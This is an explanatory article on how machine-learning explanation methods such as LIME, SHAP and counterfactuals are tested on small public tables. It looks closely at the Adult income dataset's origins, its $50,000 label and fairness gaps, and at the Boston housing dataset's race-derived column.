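# Income, House Price and Heart Disease Datasets as Tests of Machine Learning Explanations

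## How explanations are produced and tested on small tables

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make models' predictions understandable to people. A model is a program that has learned from past records to predict an outcome for a new case, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a patient has a disease. Many models are black boxes, meaning that their users either cannot see how they work or cannot understand what they see. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models in decisions about people. In response, some researchers build models simple enough to read, while others leave the black box unchanged and write a second program that explains what it does.

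Much of the research on explanations uses tabular data, which has one row per person, house or patient and one column per feature. A feature is an input that the model uses, such as age or number of bathrooms. Another column holds the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Researchers often compare their methods on the same few small public tables, which serve as testbeds. Three of the most familiar cover incomes, house prices and heart disease. External validity is the degree to which a finding holds outside the setting that produced it, such as whether a good result on one of these tables carries over to a real loan, sale or diagnosis.

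### Three small tables

In the income task, a model uses facts such as age, education, occupation and marital status, from a table known as Adult, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the house-price task, the model uses features such as size and location to predict the value of a home or of the typical home in a district. In the heart disease task, it uses age, sex and a few clinical measurements to predict whether a patient has the disease.

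Researchers chose these tables for practical reasons, although each has faults. The tables are free, they fit on any laptop, and most people already have some idea why a graduate might earn more or a larger house might cost more. The Python library scikit-learn fetches a table of California house prices with one command, and *OpenXAI* (2022), a library for testing explanations, includes Adult along with heart data from a different source, the Framingham Heart Study. Tutorials use the same tables, so researchers have often seen them as students.

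Researchers also choose datasets out of habit. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of research on algorithmic fairness, lists 118 uses of Adult and 81 of the runner-up, a set of criminal records known as COMPAS. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) reports that 77% of the publications it covers used Adult and only 2% used heart disease. It recommends using at least Adult and COMPAS for easy comparison with earlier results, and such advice keeps popular datasets in use. Fairness is a neighbouring field, so these figures are indirect evidence, but work on explanations draws on the same datasets. As late as November 2026, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, tested a new method on Adult (48,842 rows), California house prices (20,640) and heart disease (303), among other benchmarks.

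That method also shows a technical reason to use small tables. It looks for the smallest set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction however the other features vary within set limits. Refaeli and colleagues proved that when features interact, the number of checks can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of features. A computer may still finish the search on a table with 13 columns but is unlikely to finish on one with thousands.

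### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can read directly, such as a short scoring rule. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that accounts for a model's prediction after training. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a Microsoft software package of the same name, calls interpretable models "glassbox" and post-hoc methods "blackbox" explainability. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) states that a simple model is its own best explanation. A post-hoc explanation of a complex model is simpler than the model and can misdescribe it. Researchers call the accuracy of that description its faithfulness.

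A model can be open to inspection and still be hard to understand, so whether it is interpretable depends on its readers as well as its equations. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that nobody can take in a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight is shown.

A common readable model for tables is the generalized additive model. It gives every feature a curve of its own and adds up the heights of the curves:

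$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the predicted outcome, $x_j$ the value of feature $j$, $f_j$ its curve, and $\beta_0$ a starting value shared by everyone. The link function $g$ matches the sum to the type of outcome. For a yes-or-no label, it usually turns a probability into log-odds, a scale with no upper or lower limit. In an invented example, the starting value is −1.2, and a woman's marriage adds 1.1, her degree adds 0.7 and her twenty-hour working week subtracts 0.9. The total of −0.3 corresponds to a 43% chance of a high income. Each curve works as a lookup table, so someone with the plots could redo the prediction by hand. In an example that Nori and colleagues plot, the curve for age rises markedly between 20 and 50, and for one individual capital gains outweigh everything else.

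The Explainable Boosting Machine sums one curve per feature. It learns the curves by visiting the features in rotation and making a very small correction each time, so that the order of the features does not matter. It can also add terms for pairs of features. It needs these to give a degree a larger effect on the sum for married people than for single people, but the reader then has to study a surface instead of a curve.

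### LIME

For black boxes, Ribeiro and colleagues devised LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It requires no access to the inside of a model, only the ability to run it. To explain one person's prediction, the program goes through four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of that person's row, with some of the values changed.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the predictions.
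3. It gives each copy a weight, which shrinks quickly as the copy moves away from the original row.
4. It fits a linear model, restricted to a few features, to the weighted predictions.

The coefficients of the small linear model are the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, for example, allowed five features when they showed undergraduates LIME explanations of predictions on Adult. In symbols, LIME looks for

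$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black box, $g$ a candidate from the family $G$ of simple models, $\pi_x$ the weighting by nearness to the row $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ the weighted mismatch between $f$ and $g$, and $\Omega$ a penalty for complexity. The calculation is cheap. With 5,000 altered copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

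A local explanation describes the black box only near one row. A feature that matters a great deal for one 45-year-old manager may matter little across the whole table, and vice versa. If the black box's output curves sharply even near that row, no straight line will fit it well, and the explanation will be unfaithful there too. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that the program can measure this mismatch on the altered copies of the row it makes and report it to the user.

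### Shapley values

LIME is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each feature a number for its share in a prediction. Shapley values are another, and they come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. In a prediction the features are the players. The method reveals them one at a time, notes how far each one moves the prediction, and averages over every order in which the features could appear:

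$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the full set of features, $S$ is the set of features already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the proportion of feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

An invented example with two features, marital status and education, illustrates the arithmetic. Given neither feature, a model predicts a 0.24 chance that a person has a high income. The predicted chance is 0.40 given only that the person is married, 0.34 given only their education, and 0.60 given both.

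| Order in which the features appear | Marriage adds | Education adds |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage, then education | 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |
| Education, then marriage | 0.60 − 0.34 = 0.26 | 0.34 − 0.24 = 0.10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The two shares sum to 0.36, the difference between 0.24 and 0.60. Marriage alone would add 0.16 and education alone 0.10, for a total of 0.26. The remaining 0.10 arises only when both are known, and the method splits it equally. A reader who sees "marriage: 0.21" cannot tell how much of that figure comes from marriage alone. The prediction would also not necessarily fall by 0.21 if the person were single, because the figure of 0.34 is for a person whose marital status is unknown.

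Lundberg and Lee popularized the method as SHAP. They showed that, among explanations that add up one share per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The shares and the baseline sum to the prediction. A missing feature gets a share of zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's share does not fall. They also found a choice of weights that makes LIME's regression return Shapley values.

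The amount of computation grows quickly because the number of feature sets doubles with every added column. The 13 features of the heart table give 8,192 sets, which is manageable, but for larger tables the software has to sample. Calculating $v(S)$ poses a less obvious difficulty. An ordinary model needs a value in every column, so "knowing only the education" means filling in the other columns and averaging the results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out how different ways of filling them in correspond to different questions.

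### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected loan applicant may care less about each input's share in the decision than about what to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explanations for this purpose that state which changes to the inputs would have changed the result. In the paper's example, a bank refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. This explanation doesn't reveal the model's internal workings or the bank's trade secrets.

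To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered row $c$ that gets the desired result $y$ and stays close to the original row $x$:

$$c = \arg\min_{c}\; \text{yloss}(f(c), y) + |x - c|$$

The first term is large while the model still returns the unwanted answer, and the second grows with the size of the change. Usually, many different changes would produce the wanted answer, so *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduces DiCE, a tool that returns several at once and adds a reward for differences among them. The paper tests DiCE on Adult and three other tables.

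The result then depends on how closeness is measured. DiCE divides a change in a number, such as hours worked, by the typical spread of that column. It counts any change in a category as 1. Unless the user sets other weights, going from high school to a doctorate counts as just as large a change as moving from one line of work to another.

### Three levels of testing

All these methods return something that looks like an explanation, so researchers need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted the available tests into three levels in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, and later work still uses their names for those levels.

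Functionally grounded evaluation tests explanations without human participants. Researchers choose a measurable property to stand in for quality, such as the number of features in the explanation or its faithfulness to the model, and compute a score, which requires only a public table and a laptop. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once tests with people had shown that the type of model or explanation is understandable. In practice, the score can replace tests with people altogether. To test whether a person could learn a model's behaviour from DiCE's examples, Mothilal and colleagues trained a very simple algorithm on the examples and counted how often its predictions matched the model's. This relies on people extrapolating rationally from the examples.

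Human-grounded evaluation asks lay people to do a simplified task. They may choose the better of two explanations, or work out what would have to change for the model's output to change. In forward simulation, they predict what the model will output for a new case. Familiar tables are convenient for this but risky, because a participant can do well on Adult without understanding the model, by guessing who has a high income. Hase and Bansal guarded against that by balancing the cases the model got right with those it got wrong. They also tested people on different rows from the ones explained, since a LIME explanation displays the predicted probability, which reveals the answer.

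The last level, application-grounded evaluation, tests explanations with the intended users doing the real task. For instance, a researcher might check whether doctors making diagnoses catch more errors when they have explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim added a demanding comparison with how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. Such tests are slow and expensive, and need a willing institution. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, came close to this level when they gave Shapley values to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, using both public tables such as Adult and real transactions.

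A score from a formula or a simplified task is evidence about real use only if someone has shown that it correlates with success there. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed as open problems which formulas predict success in which applications, and which features of a real task a simplified one has to keep.

### How rarely papers test with people

Most papers on explainable AI don't include tests with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. They narrowed these to the 253 whose title or abstract combined a word such as "human" or "user" with one such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". They read those by hand, set 16 aside as off topic, and found 128 that included a test of the method on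 people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254. Suh had expected 30% or 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works.

The figure is almost certainly too low. The list of search words contains neither "study" nor "participant", so the search missed any paper whose abstract contained "a user study with 40 participants" but none of the listed phrases. A few months after Suh's count, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers that contain a user study, compared with Suh's 128, in *Position*, which argues that the field needs better user studies. Those 607 papers would be about 3% of Suh's total, but this is a rough comparison because the two teams drew on different pools. Even with the tenfold error that Suh and colleagues allowed for, the share would be only 7%.

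*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of some 300 papers from leading AI conferences, found user tests in about one in five. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few chosen examples. The share of papers with user tests therefore ranges from a few per cent of everything published to perhaps a fifth at selective conferences.

Not every test is informative. Thirteen of Suh's 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies poorly represented real users and settings. Most also lacked a baseline or a placebo explanation, which looks like a real explanation but carries no information about the model. Without such a control, researchers cannot tell whether an explanation's content helped or merely its presence.

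### True of the model, true of the world, useful to a person

An explanation can describe the model accurately, describe the world accurately, or help a person, and it can do any one of these without the others.

A counterfactual is always true of the model, since the program has run the altered row and recorded the answer, but it may not make sense in the world. Mothilal and colleagues warned that a search which changes each feature separately may produce advice to get a higher degree and become younger. *Navigating the Structured What-If Spaces* (2023), a paper on a rival method, reproduces a DiCE counterfactual from Adult for a person who is both "Divorced" and "Husband". The model would have predicted a high income for that row, though no such person can exist. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that a counterfactual describes what the decision-maker believes, whether or not the belief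 is sound. The invented Shapley example has the same limit, because its 0.21 for marriage correctly describes a prediction but gives no reason to expect a pay rise after the wedding.

An explanation can also reflect patterns in the data but misdescribe the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict deaths from health survey records, leaving out body mass index. One way of computing Shapley values still gave body mass index credit because it is correlated with features the model did use, such as waist size. This credit is wrong as a description of the model but may be a useful clue about the data, and Chen and colleagues argued that the right choice of method depends on the purpose. In their tests, rejected borrowers gained more from explanations true to the model, while a search for genes behind a simulated drug response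 did better with explanations true to the data. Even explanations true to the data may not be true of the world, because data can be incomplete and contain coincidental patterns.

How useful an explanation is depends on who reads it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it scored 94% on held-out examples. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. The explanation was valuable to a developer because it accurately described the model and exposed a pattern that does not hold in the real world, but it would have taught a reader nothing about atheism.

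Even a perfectly faithful explanation may fail to help its reader. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict the decisions of a simulated AI from highlighted stretches of a line graph. They used invented data so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge, and they made the highlighting 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Participants' accuracy was lower at 70% than at 100% but fell no further at 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance. When asked what pattern the AI had used, some participants who had predicted accurately described the wrong one.

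## The Adult income dataset: predicting who earned over $50,000 in 1994

The Adult dataset is a table of 48,842 people who took part in a United States government survey in 1994. Each row has 14 features and a label for whether the person's income was above $50,000 a year, which was true of about 24%. Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi of the computer company Silicon Graphics donated the table in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets. Kohavi used it that year to compare the accuracy of prediction algorithms.

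The features are age, type of employer, education (as both a category and a number), marital status, occupation, relationship to the rest of the household, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly working hours, country of birth and a survey weight. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* page (1996), Becker kept only people over 16 who worked some hours and had an income above $100 and a survey weight above 1. The table therefore covers people with jobs, not all adults.

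### Tracing the table to its source

For 25 years the documentation gave the dataset's source only as the "1994 Census database", which could have meant any of several collections of data published by the Census Bureau. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used the documentation of a larger dataset, which Kohavi had also helped to create, to trace the data to the Current Population Survey. This is a monthly survey of about 60,000 households used to calculate the official unemployment figures, and the income data came from extra questions added once a year.

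The 1994 file had more than 400 variables that might correspond to Adult's columns. For each column, the researchers searched for candidates by keyword and worked out by hand how the survey's codes translated into Adult's. They looked for every person in Adult among the survey's records, and accepted a variable only if all 48,842 rows had an exact match on it and on every variable accepted before it.

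Thirteen of the 15 columns, counting the label, passed this test. Country of birth passed once the researchers treated Russia and Guyana as unknown, though they could not discover why this was necessary. The survey weight had no exact match. Their rebuilt table has 49,531 rows, 689 more than Adult, probably because they could not apply Becker's condition on the weight. It keeps each person's income in dollars, whereas Adult records only whether it was over $50,000.

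### The $50,000 line

In the 1994 data, $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. The median was $26,000. A program that always answered "low" would therefore be right for about 76% of people overall, 88% of Black people and 89% of women.

Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a standard model that adds up weighted features, and compared its accuracy across these groups. The difference between its accuracy and that of always giving the same answer shows how much the model contributed.

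| Group | Always answering "low" | Logistic regression | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% | 9 |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% | about 3 |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% | about 4 |

Judged by accuracy alone, the model seems to work best for the groups with the smallest share of high earners. Ding and colleagues called this untypical, since models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. Most of the apparent success comes from the $50,000 threshold, which few people in these groups exceeded. Compared with always predicting $50,000 or less, the model makes over a third fewer errors overall, but only a little over a quarter fewer for Black people.

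Overall accuracy can also hide differences in error rates between groups. Ding and colleagues trained a stronger model, which combines many small decision trees, on their rebuilt table. Its accuracy was 86.4%, but it correctly identified only 46.5% of Black high earners, compared with 58.0% of White high earners.

With incomes in dollars, the researchers could also move the line. They tried values from $6,000 to about $70,000, trained a model at each one, and measured two gaps between men and women:

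$$\text{parity gap} = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid \text{man}) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid \text{woman})$$

$$\text{opportunity gap} = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid \text{man}, Y = 1) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid \text{woman}, Y = 1)$$

Here $Y = 1$ means that a person earned over \$50,000, and $\hat Y = 1$ means that the model predicts they did. The parity gap compares how often the model makes this prediction for men and for women. The opportunity gap makes the same comparison only among people who did earn over \$50,000.

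Both gaps changed substantially as the income line moved. So did the effects of three standard ways to close the parity gap, which alter the data before training, constrain the training, or adjust each group's cut-off afterwards. Closing the gap reduced accuracy far more with the line near $25,000 than with the line near $50,000. When the researchers constrained the training, the opportunity gap grew steadily as the line rose. At the highest values, so few people were above the line that the estimates were too uncertain to compare the methods usefully. Someone who knew only Adult would underestimate how much accuracy is lost by closing the parity gap when the line is around the median income.

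Explanations also depend on the $50,000 threshold, although Ding and colleagues did not test explanations. On Adult, an explanation accounts for a prediction of whether someone is in the best-paid quarter. Capital gains may matter a great deal for that prediction and hardly at all for predicting who earns more than $26,000. A researcher who explains predictions for randomly chosen rows will also mostly be explaining why someone is "low".

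### What four of the columns measure

Explanations of models trained on Adult usually look sensible. *FairLint-DL* (2026), a tool that helps programmers look for unfairness in neural networks, applied SHAP and LIME to a network trained on Adult. Both methods ranked the numerical education column and age among the top influences on the network's predictions. This agreement is some evidence that both methods describe the network correctly, but it isn't evidence that another year of education would raise anyone's pay. For several other columns, even the direction of influence is in doubt.

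**Marital status** is a correlate of income that may also be a cause. Marriage might raise pay, good pay might make marriage more likely, or age might raise the chance of both. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three causal discovery programs on Adult. Such programs try to work out which variables influence which from the statistical patterns in a table. The results differed:

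- The program called PC drew a direct arrow from sex to income, along with indirect routes through marital status, relationship, type of employer and working hours.
- GES drew far fewer arrows. It kept a direct path from sex to income but found none from race.
- FCI, which allows for causes missing from the table, left most directions unresolved. Among race, sex, age and marital status, only marital status had a fully directed path to income.

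An analyst who ran only FCI might report that marriage affects income and that the effect of sex is unknown, while one who ran only GES might report that race has no effect. Zanna and colleagues warn in particular against treating a missing arrow as proof of no effect, because its absence depends on the program and the available columns as well as on the world. Adult has no column for discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to schooling, any of which could affect the columns it does have. Three programs built to find causes disagree on this table, so a feature attribution, which is not designed to find causes, cannot settle what affects income.

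**Relationship** largely reflects how the survey describes a household. Its values are husband, wife, own child, other relative, unmarried and not in family. "Husband" records both sex and marital status, which already have their own columns. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026) scored features by how they affect a model's fairness and found that "Relationship: Husband" was the most biased of Adult's 96 columns, counting each category as a column. Deleting the sex column would leave this one in place. A method that divides credit among features has to split the shared information among sex, marital status and relationship, and their shares depend on how the method treats overlapping columns. A reader who sees a small share for sex could wrongly conclude that the model makes little use of it.

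**Capital gains**, the profits from selling assets such as shares, are probably part of the label. Becker's selection rule uses a survey field called AGI, which Capital Research Associates (2000) list as adjusted gross income, with capital gains in a separate field. Adjusted gross income is a tax figure that includes taxable capital gains. If the label comes from the AGI field, as seems likely, a large gain predicts a high income partly because the gain is counted in that income. Marital status would also be harder to interpret, since a couple who file a joint tax return share one adjusted gross income.

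Capital gains add directly to income, but this arithmetic does not fully explain why they help predict it. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool for querying decision trees, models that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests. In one of the paper's trees, a capital gain just above $5,119 is enough to change some predictions from "low" to "high", though it is only about a tenth of $50,000. The tree uses the gain as a sign of other income or wealth, so the gain is also a correlate of high income.

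The details of such rules can be arbitrary. State and colleagues trained two trees on separate halves of Adult and asked what would lead each to predict a high income for a 61-year-old man. With his other details within set limits, the first tree's rules require a capital gain between $5,095.50 and $5,316.50, or one above $7,055.50. A gain of $6,000 satisfies neither rule, though it is hard to think of an economic reason why $5,200 should be better evidence of a high income. The lowest limit in the second tree is $5,119, so a gain of $5,100 would be enough for the first tree but not the second. An explanation that reports these limits exactly can be faithful to the tree even if the limits depend on which people happened to be in the sample.

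Each respondent's survey weight is roughly the number of people they represent in the population. The Census Bureau sets the weights so that the totals agree with separate population estimates by state, age, sex, race and Hispanic origin. *Retiring Adult* left the weight out of its experiments because it is not a property of an individual. It may still help a model, because people with similar characteristics in the same state tend to have similar weights. The weight may therefore contain some information about state and Hispanic origin, neither of which has its own column in Adult. An attribution that assigns importance to the weight could thus be correct about the model, but a counterfactual explanation that involved changing the weight would be meaningless as advice.

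### An income survey recast as a bank

Some papers treat Adult's income label as a decision. In the supplement to *REASONX*, State and colleagues imagine a bank that assesses credit applications automatically. They use a decision tree built from eight of Adult's features and treat a prediction of at most $50,000 as a refusal. The tree is 80.2% accurate, about four percentage points better than always predicting at most $50,000.

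The imagined applicant is a 19-year-old man with some college education, a 40-hour work week and no capital gains. He asks why the bank rejected him. The tool returns the rule he met: a capital gain of at most $5,119, an education level below a set point and an age of 30 or under. He then asks how he could "receive the credit". When the researchers rule out changing his age, the smallest change that would work is a capital gain of $5,119.01.

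The Adult dataset contains no credit applications, lenders, loan amounts or repayment records. The 19-year-old's row records only what he told the Census Bureau about his circumstances. Wachter and colleagues described a bank that would have lent at an income of £45,000, so their counterfactual stated a condition on which an institution would act. A counterfactual on Adult states only that a model would have predicted a higher income for someone with a larger capital gain. No one can check whether advice based on it would have worked, because no institution made a decision about the person. When a lender refuses credit, US law requires it to give reasons, and these can be checked against what the lender did.

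State and colleagues acknowledge that their cases are constructed and do not represent real conditions. They also warn that a model may change before anyone can act on its advice, and that the closest change is not always the easiest. Still, they describe the paper's setting as the credit domain, although they could have chosen one of the four credit datasets in their experiments instead.

Their technical results do not depend on the bank scenario. On Adult, *REASONX* found counterfactuals much closer to the original rows than DiCE did. With no restrictions on what could change, the average distance was at most 0.065 for *REASONX* and at least 0.821 for DiCE, on a scale where changing one feature across its whole range counts as 1. DiCE always returned an answer, while *REASONX* did so for 96% of the rows. These numbers measure how well each program searches, whatever the label represents.

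Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues study a similar problem in *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026). Engineers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, and a recommended change that would have altered the original model's prediction may not alter the compressed model's. On Adult, 12.1% of the recommended changes failed in this way under a compression method designed to preserve accuracy, and 6.1% did under the researchers' own method. This is a useful warning about compression. Yahyati and colleagues also call such recommendations a promise about which actions would work, but no one can make or keep that promise on Adult.

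Other papers reframe the dataset with a brief label. *Uncertainty-Aware Fairness-Adaptive Classification Trees* (2024) classifies Adult as a finance dataset. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include income prediction among "fairness-critical decision domains" and call an income above $50,000 the favourable label. A high income is good to have, but whether predicting one is good for a person depends on how the prediction is used. It would help a mortgage applicant and harm someone applying for means-tested benefits. Adult has no specified use, so a researcher who wants to know whether an explanation helps the person it is about has to invent a use.

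### ACSIncome

Ding and colleagues built several replacements for Adult, which they distribute in a Python package called folktables. The closest, ACSIncome, comes from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. Its selection rules resemble Becker's. It includes people over 16 who worked at least an hour a week and had an income of at least $100.

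| | Adult | ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48,842 | 1,599,229 in the 2018 national table |
| Years | 1994 | 2014 to 2018, each separate |
| Places | United States, with no column for state | 50 states and Puerto Rico, each separate |
| Features | 14 | 10 |
| Income line | fixed at $50,000 | $50,000 unless the user changes it |
| People below $50,000 | 76% | 63% in 2018 |

The new table fixes many of the old one's problems. Its source is documented, and users can choose the income threshold. Even at $50,000, the two classes are more balanced, which leaves more room for a model to improve on a constant prediction. On the 2018 data, logistic regression reached 77.1% accuracy and boosted trees 79.7%, compared with 63.1% for a constant prediction. The features listed in *Retiring Adult* include only one version of education and omit capital gains and the survey weight. They still include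 marital status and relationship, which raise the same problems of interpretation as before.

Because the data came in separate tables for each state, Ding and colleagues could test external validity by training models on data from California, Texas, Indiana and New York and trying each one in all the other states. Accuracy and the parity gap between White and Black people varied widely from state to state, and either could rise or fall. When the researchers adjusted a model to give both groups equal rates of "high" predictions in its home state, the rates were often unequal in other states.

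The effects of fairness methods also varied from place to place. Altering the data before training narrowed the parity gap by about ten points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Adjusting the cut-offs for each group lowered accuracy by less than one point in some places and by close to five in others. Results varied less over time than between places. A model trained on national data from 2014 was slightly less accurate by 2018, and its parity gap barely changed.

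More data did not remove the disparities. Boosted trees trained on ACSIncome correctly identified 66.5% of White high earners and 51.7% of Black high earners, a gap of 14.8 points, compared with 11.5 on the rebuilt 1994 table. These experiments measured predictions, not explanations. But an explanation describes a particular model, so if a model trained in California behaves differently in Indiana, a user study or faithfulness score from one national sample is weak evidence about either state.

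ACSIncome still has Adult's largest limitation, because its label records a person's income and not a decision that someone made about the person. The package's four other tasks, which concern employment, moving house, travel time to work and public health insurance, have the same limitation. Insurance comes closest to a decision, since an agency decides who qualifies, but the label records whether a person has coverage, which also depends on whether they choose to apply. Ding and colleagues state explicitly that they offer the data for comparing methods, not as a study of inequality in any of these areas. They also point out that all of it comes from the United States.

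### Why researchers still use Adult

Ding and colleagues set out to retire Adult, but they also offer the best defence of it. They note that the Census Bureau has decades of experience designing surveys, invests heavily in data quality and documents its methods. Many other machine learning datasets contain whatever their makers could collect, sometimes without the consent of the people in them and with labels added by poorly paid workers. Some Census surveys, including the one behind ACSIncome, also have high response rates because the law requires people to answer.

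This defence is weaker for Adult than for the survey it came from. A well-drawn sample represents the population only if the analyst applies the survey weights, and a model that drops the weight or treats it as one more feature gives every row equal importance. Good sampling also doesn't turn a record of income into a record of a decision. It does mean that the rows describe real people with realistic combinations of age, job and working hours, which is useful for comparing how fast two explanation methods run or how closely they track a model.

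Researchers still use Adult despite the newer datasets meant to replace it. In 2021, Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it. *Adult Census Dataset*, a page in the documentation of the fairness package Fairlearn, says the newer data are meant to replace Adult, and *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) urged researchers to turn to new datasets. In December 2025, *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* still used Adult as one of four standard benchmarks. Li and colleagues, Yahyati and colleagues and *FairLint-DL* all used it in 2026. Zanna and colleagues chose it that October partly because of what it omits. These are only examples, and most concern fairness, but they show that Adult was still a routine choice five years after its proposed retirement.

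Papers that use Adult do not always use the same table. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) used 47,621 people, *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) used 46,033, and *FairLint-DL* used 32,561, only the portion that Becker and Kohavi set aside for training. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) kept 12 features, and State and colleagues kept eight. Differences in columns matter especially for feature attributions. When a column is missing, the columns correlated with it are credited with its effect, so two papers can report different feature rankings on Adult without contradicting each other.

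Even so, *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a collection of fairness tests, includes Adult "for parity with prior work", although it describes the folktables data as the improved version. Some researchers now report results on both datasets. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* uses Adult and ACSIncome data from California, Texas and New York, with an income threshold of $50,000 in each. *Where to Intervene?* also uses both, but lowers the ACSIncome threshold to the median, $38,000, so that always predicting the same class would be right only about half the time.

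## The Boston housing dataset and its replacements

The Boston housing dataset describes 506 small areas of Greater Boston around 1970. Its label is the median value of the owner-occupied homes in each area, and its 13 features include the average number of rooms, the crime rate, the property tax rate and air pollution. The machine learning libraries scikit-learn and TensorFlow supplied it for practice, and many papers used it to compare prediction algorithms. Scikit-learn removed it in 2022, chiefly because of a column calculated from the Black share of the population. That column also makes explanations harder to test, because its formula discards information.

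### A study of the price of clean air

The data come from economics. Harrison and Rubinfeld (1978), in *Hedonic Housing Prices and the Demand for Clean Air*, wanted to estimate what households would pay for less pollution. Nobody sells clean air directly, but a home in a clean area may cost more than an otherwise identical home in a polluted one. Harrison and Rubinfeld used that difference in four steps:

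1. They fitted an equation that predicts the median home value of a census tract, a small area for which the Census Bureau publishes figures, from pollution and 12 other features.
2. From the equation, they calculated how much a slight fall in pollution would add to home values in each tract.
3. They worked out how this amount varies with pollution and household income.
4. They applied the result to federal limits on car exhaust and arrived at an average benefit of $83 per household per year.

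Harrison and Rubinfeld included the 12 other features to avoid attributing the effects of other factors to pollution. Leaving out distance to jobs and access to highways lowered the benefit to $47, because the most polluted tracts were also the most convenient. Leaving out the share of "lower status" residents raised it to $105. They warned of "the dangers of interpreting coefficients in poorly specified equations".

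In the Boston dataset, pollution has a correlation of −0.83 with distance to jobs, and the property tax rate has a correlation of 0.91 with highway access. How feature attributions split the credit within each pair depends on the attribution method, as it does for sex and relationship in Adult.

Some columns also measure things less directly than their names suggest. The pollution figures come from a computer simulation of Boston's air, and the regression relating the simulation to 19 monitoring stations explained only 51% of the variation in nitrogen oxides. The property tax rate, pupil-teacher ratio and highway access describe whole towns rather than individual tracts. A flexible model could use their combination to identify the town, and the importance an explanation then assigns to the pupil-teacher ratio might have little to do with schools.

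### Two shares behind one value of B

The column calculated from race is called B:

$$B = 1000\,(B_k - 0.63)^2$$

Here $B_k$ is the Black share of the population, from 0 to 1. Squaring removes the sign, so B depends on how far the share is from 0.63 but not on whether it is higher or lower. Shares of 0.53 and 0.73 both give a B of 10.

| Value of B | Black share of the population |
|---|---|
| 396.9 | 0 |
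| 200 | 0.18 |
| 136.9 | 0.26 or 1 |
| 50 | 0.41 or 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.53 or 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.63 |

Every value of B above 0 and up to 136.9 fits two Black shares of the population, one on each side of 0.63. This ambiguity affects all areas with a Black share between 0.26 and 1, except at exactly 0.63. The deprecation notice in scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.load_boston* calls B "non-invertible", which is true of the formula as a whole, but values above 136.9 fit only one share. Three of the first five rows have a B of 396.9, which means no Black residents, and the other two have values that correspond to shares below 1%.

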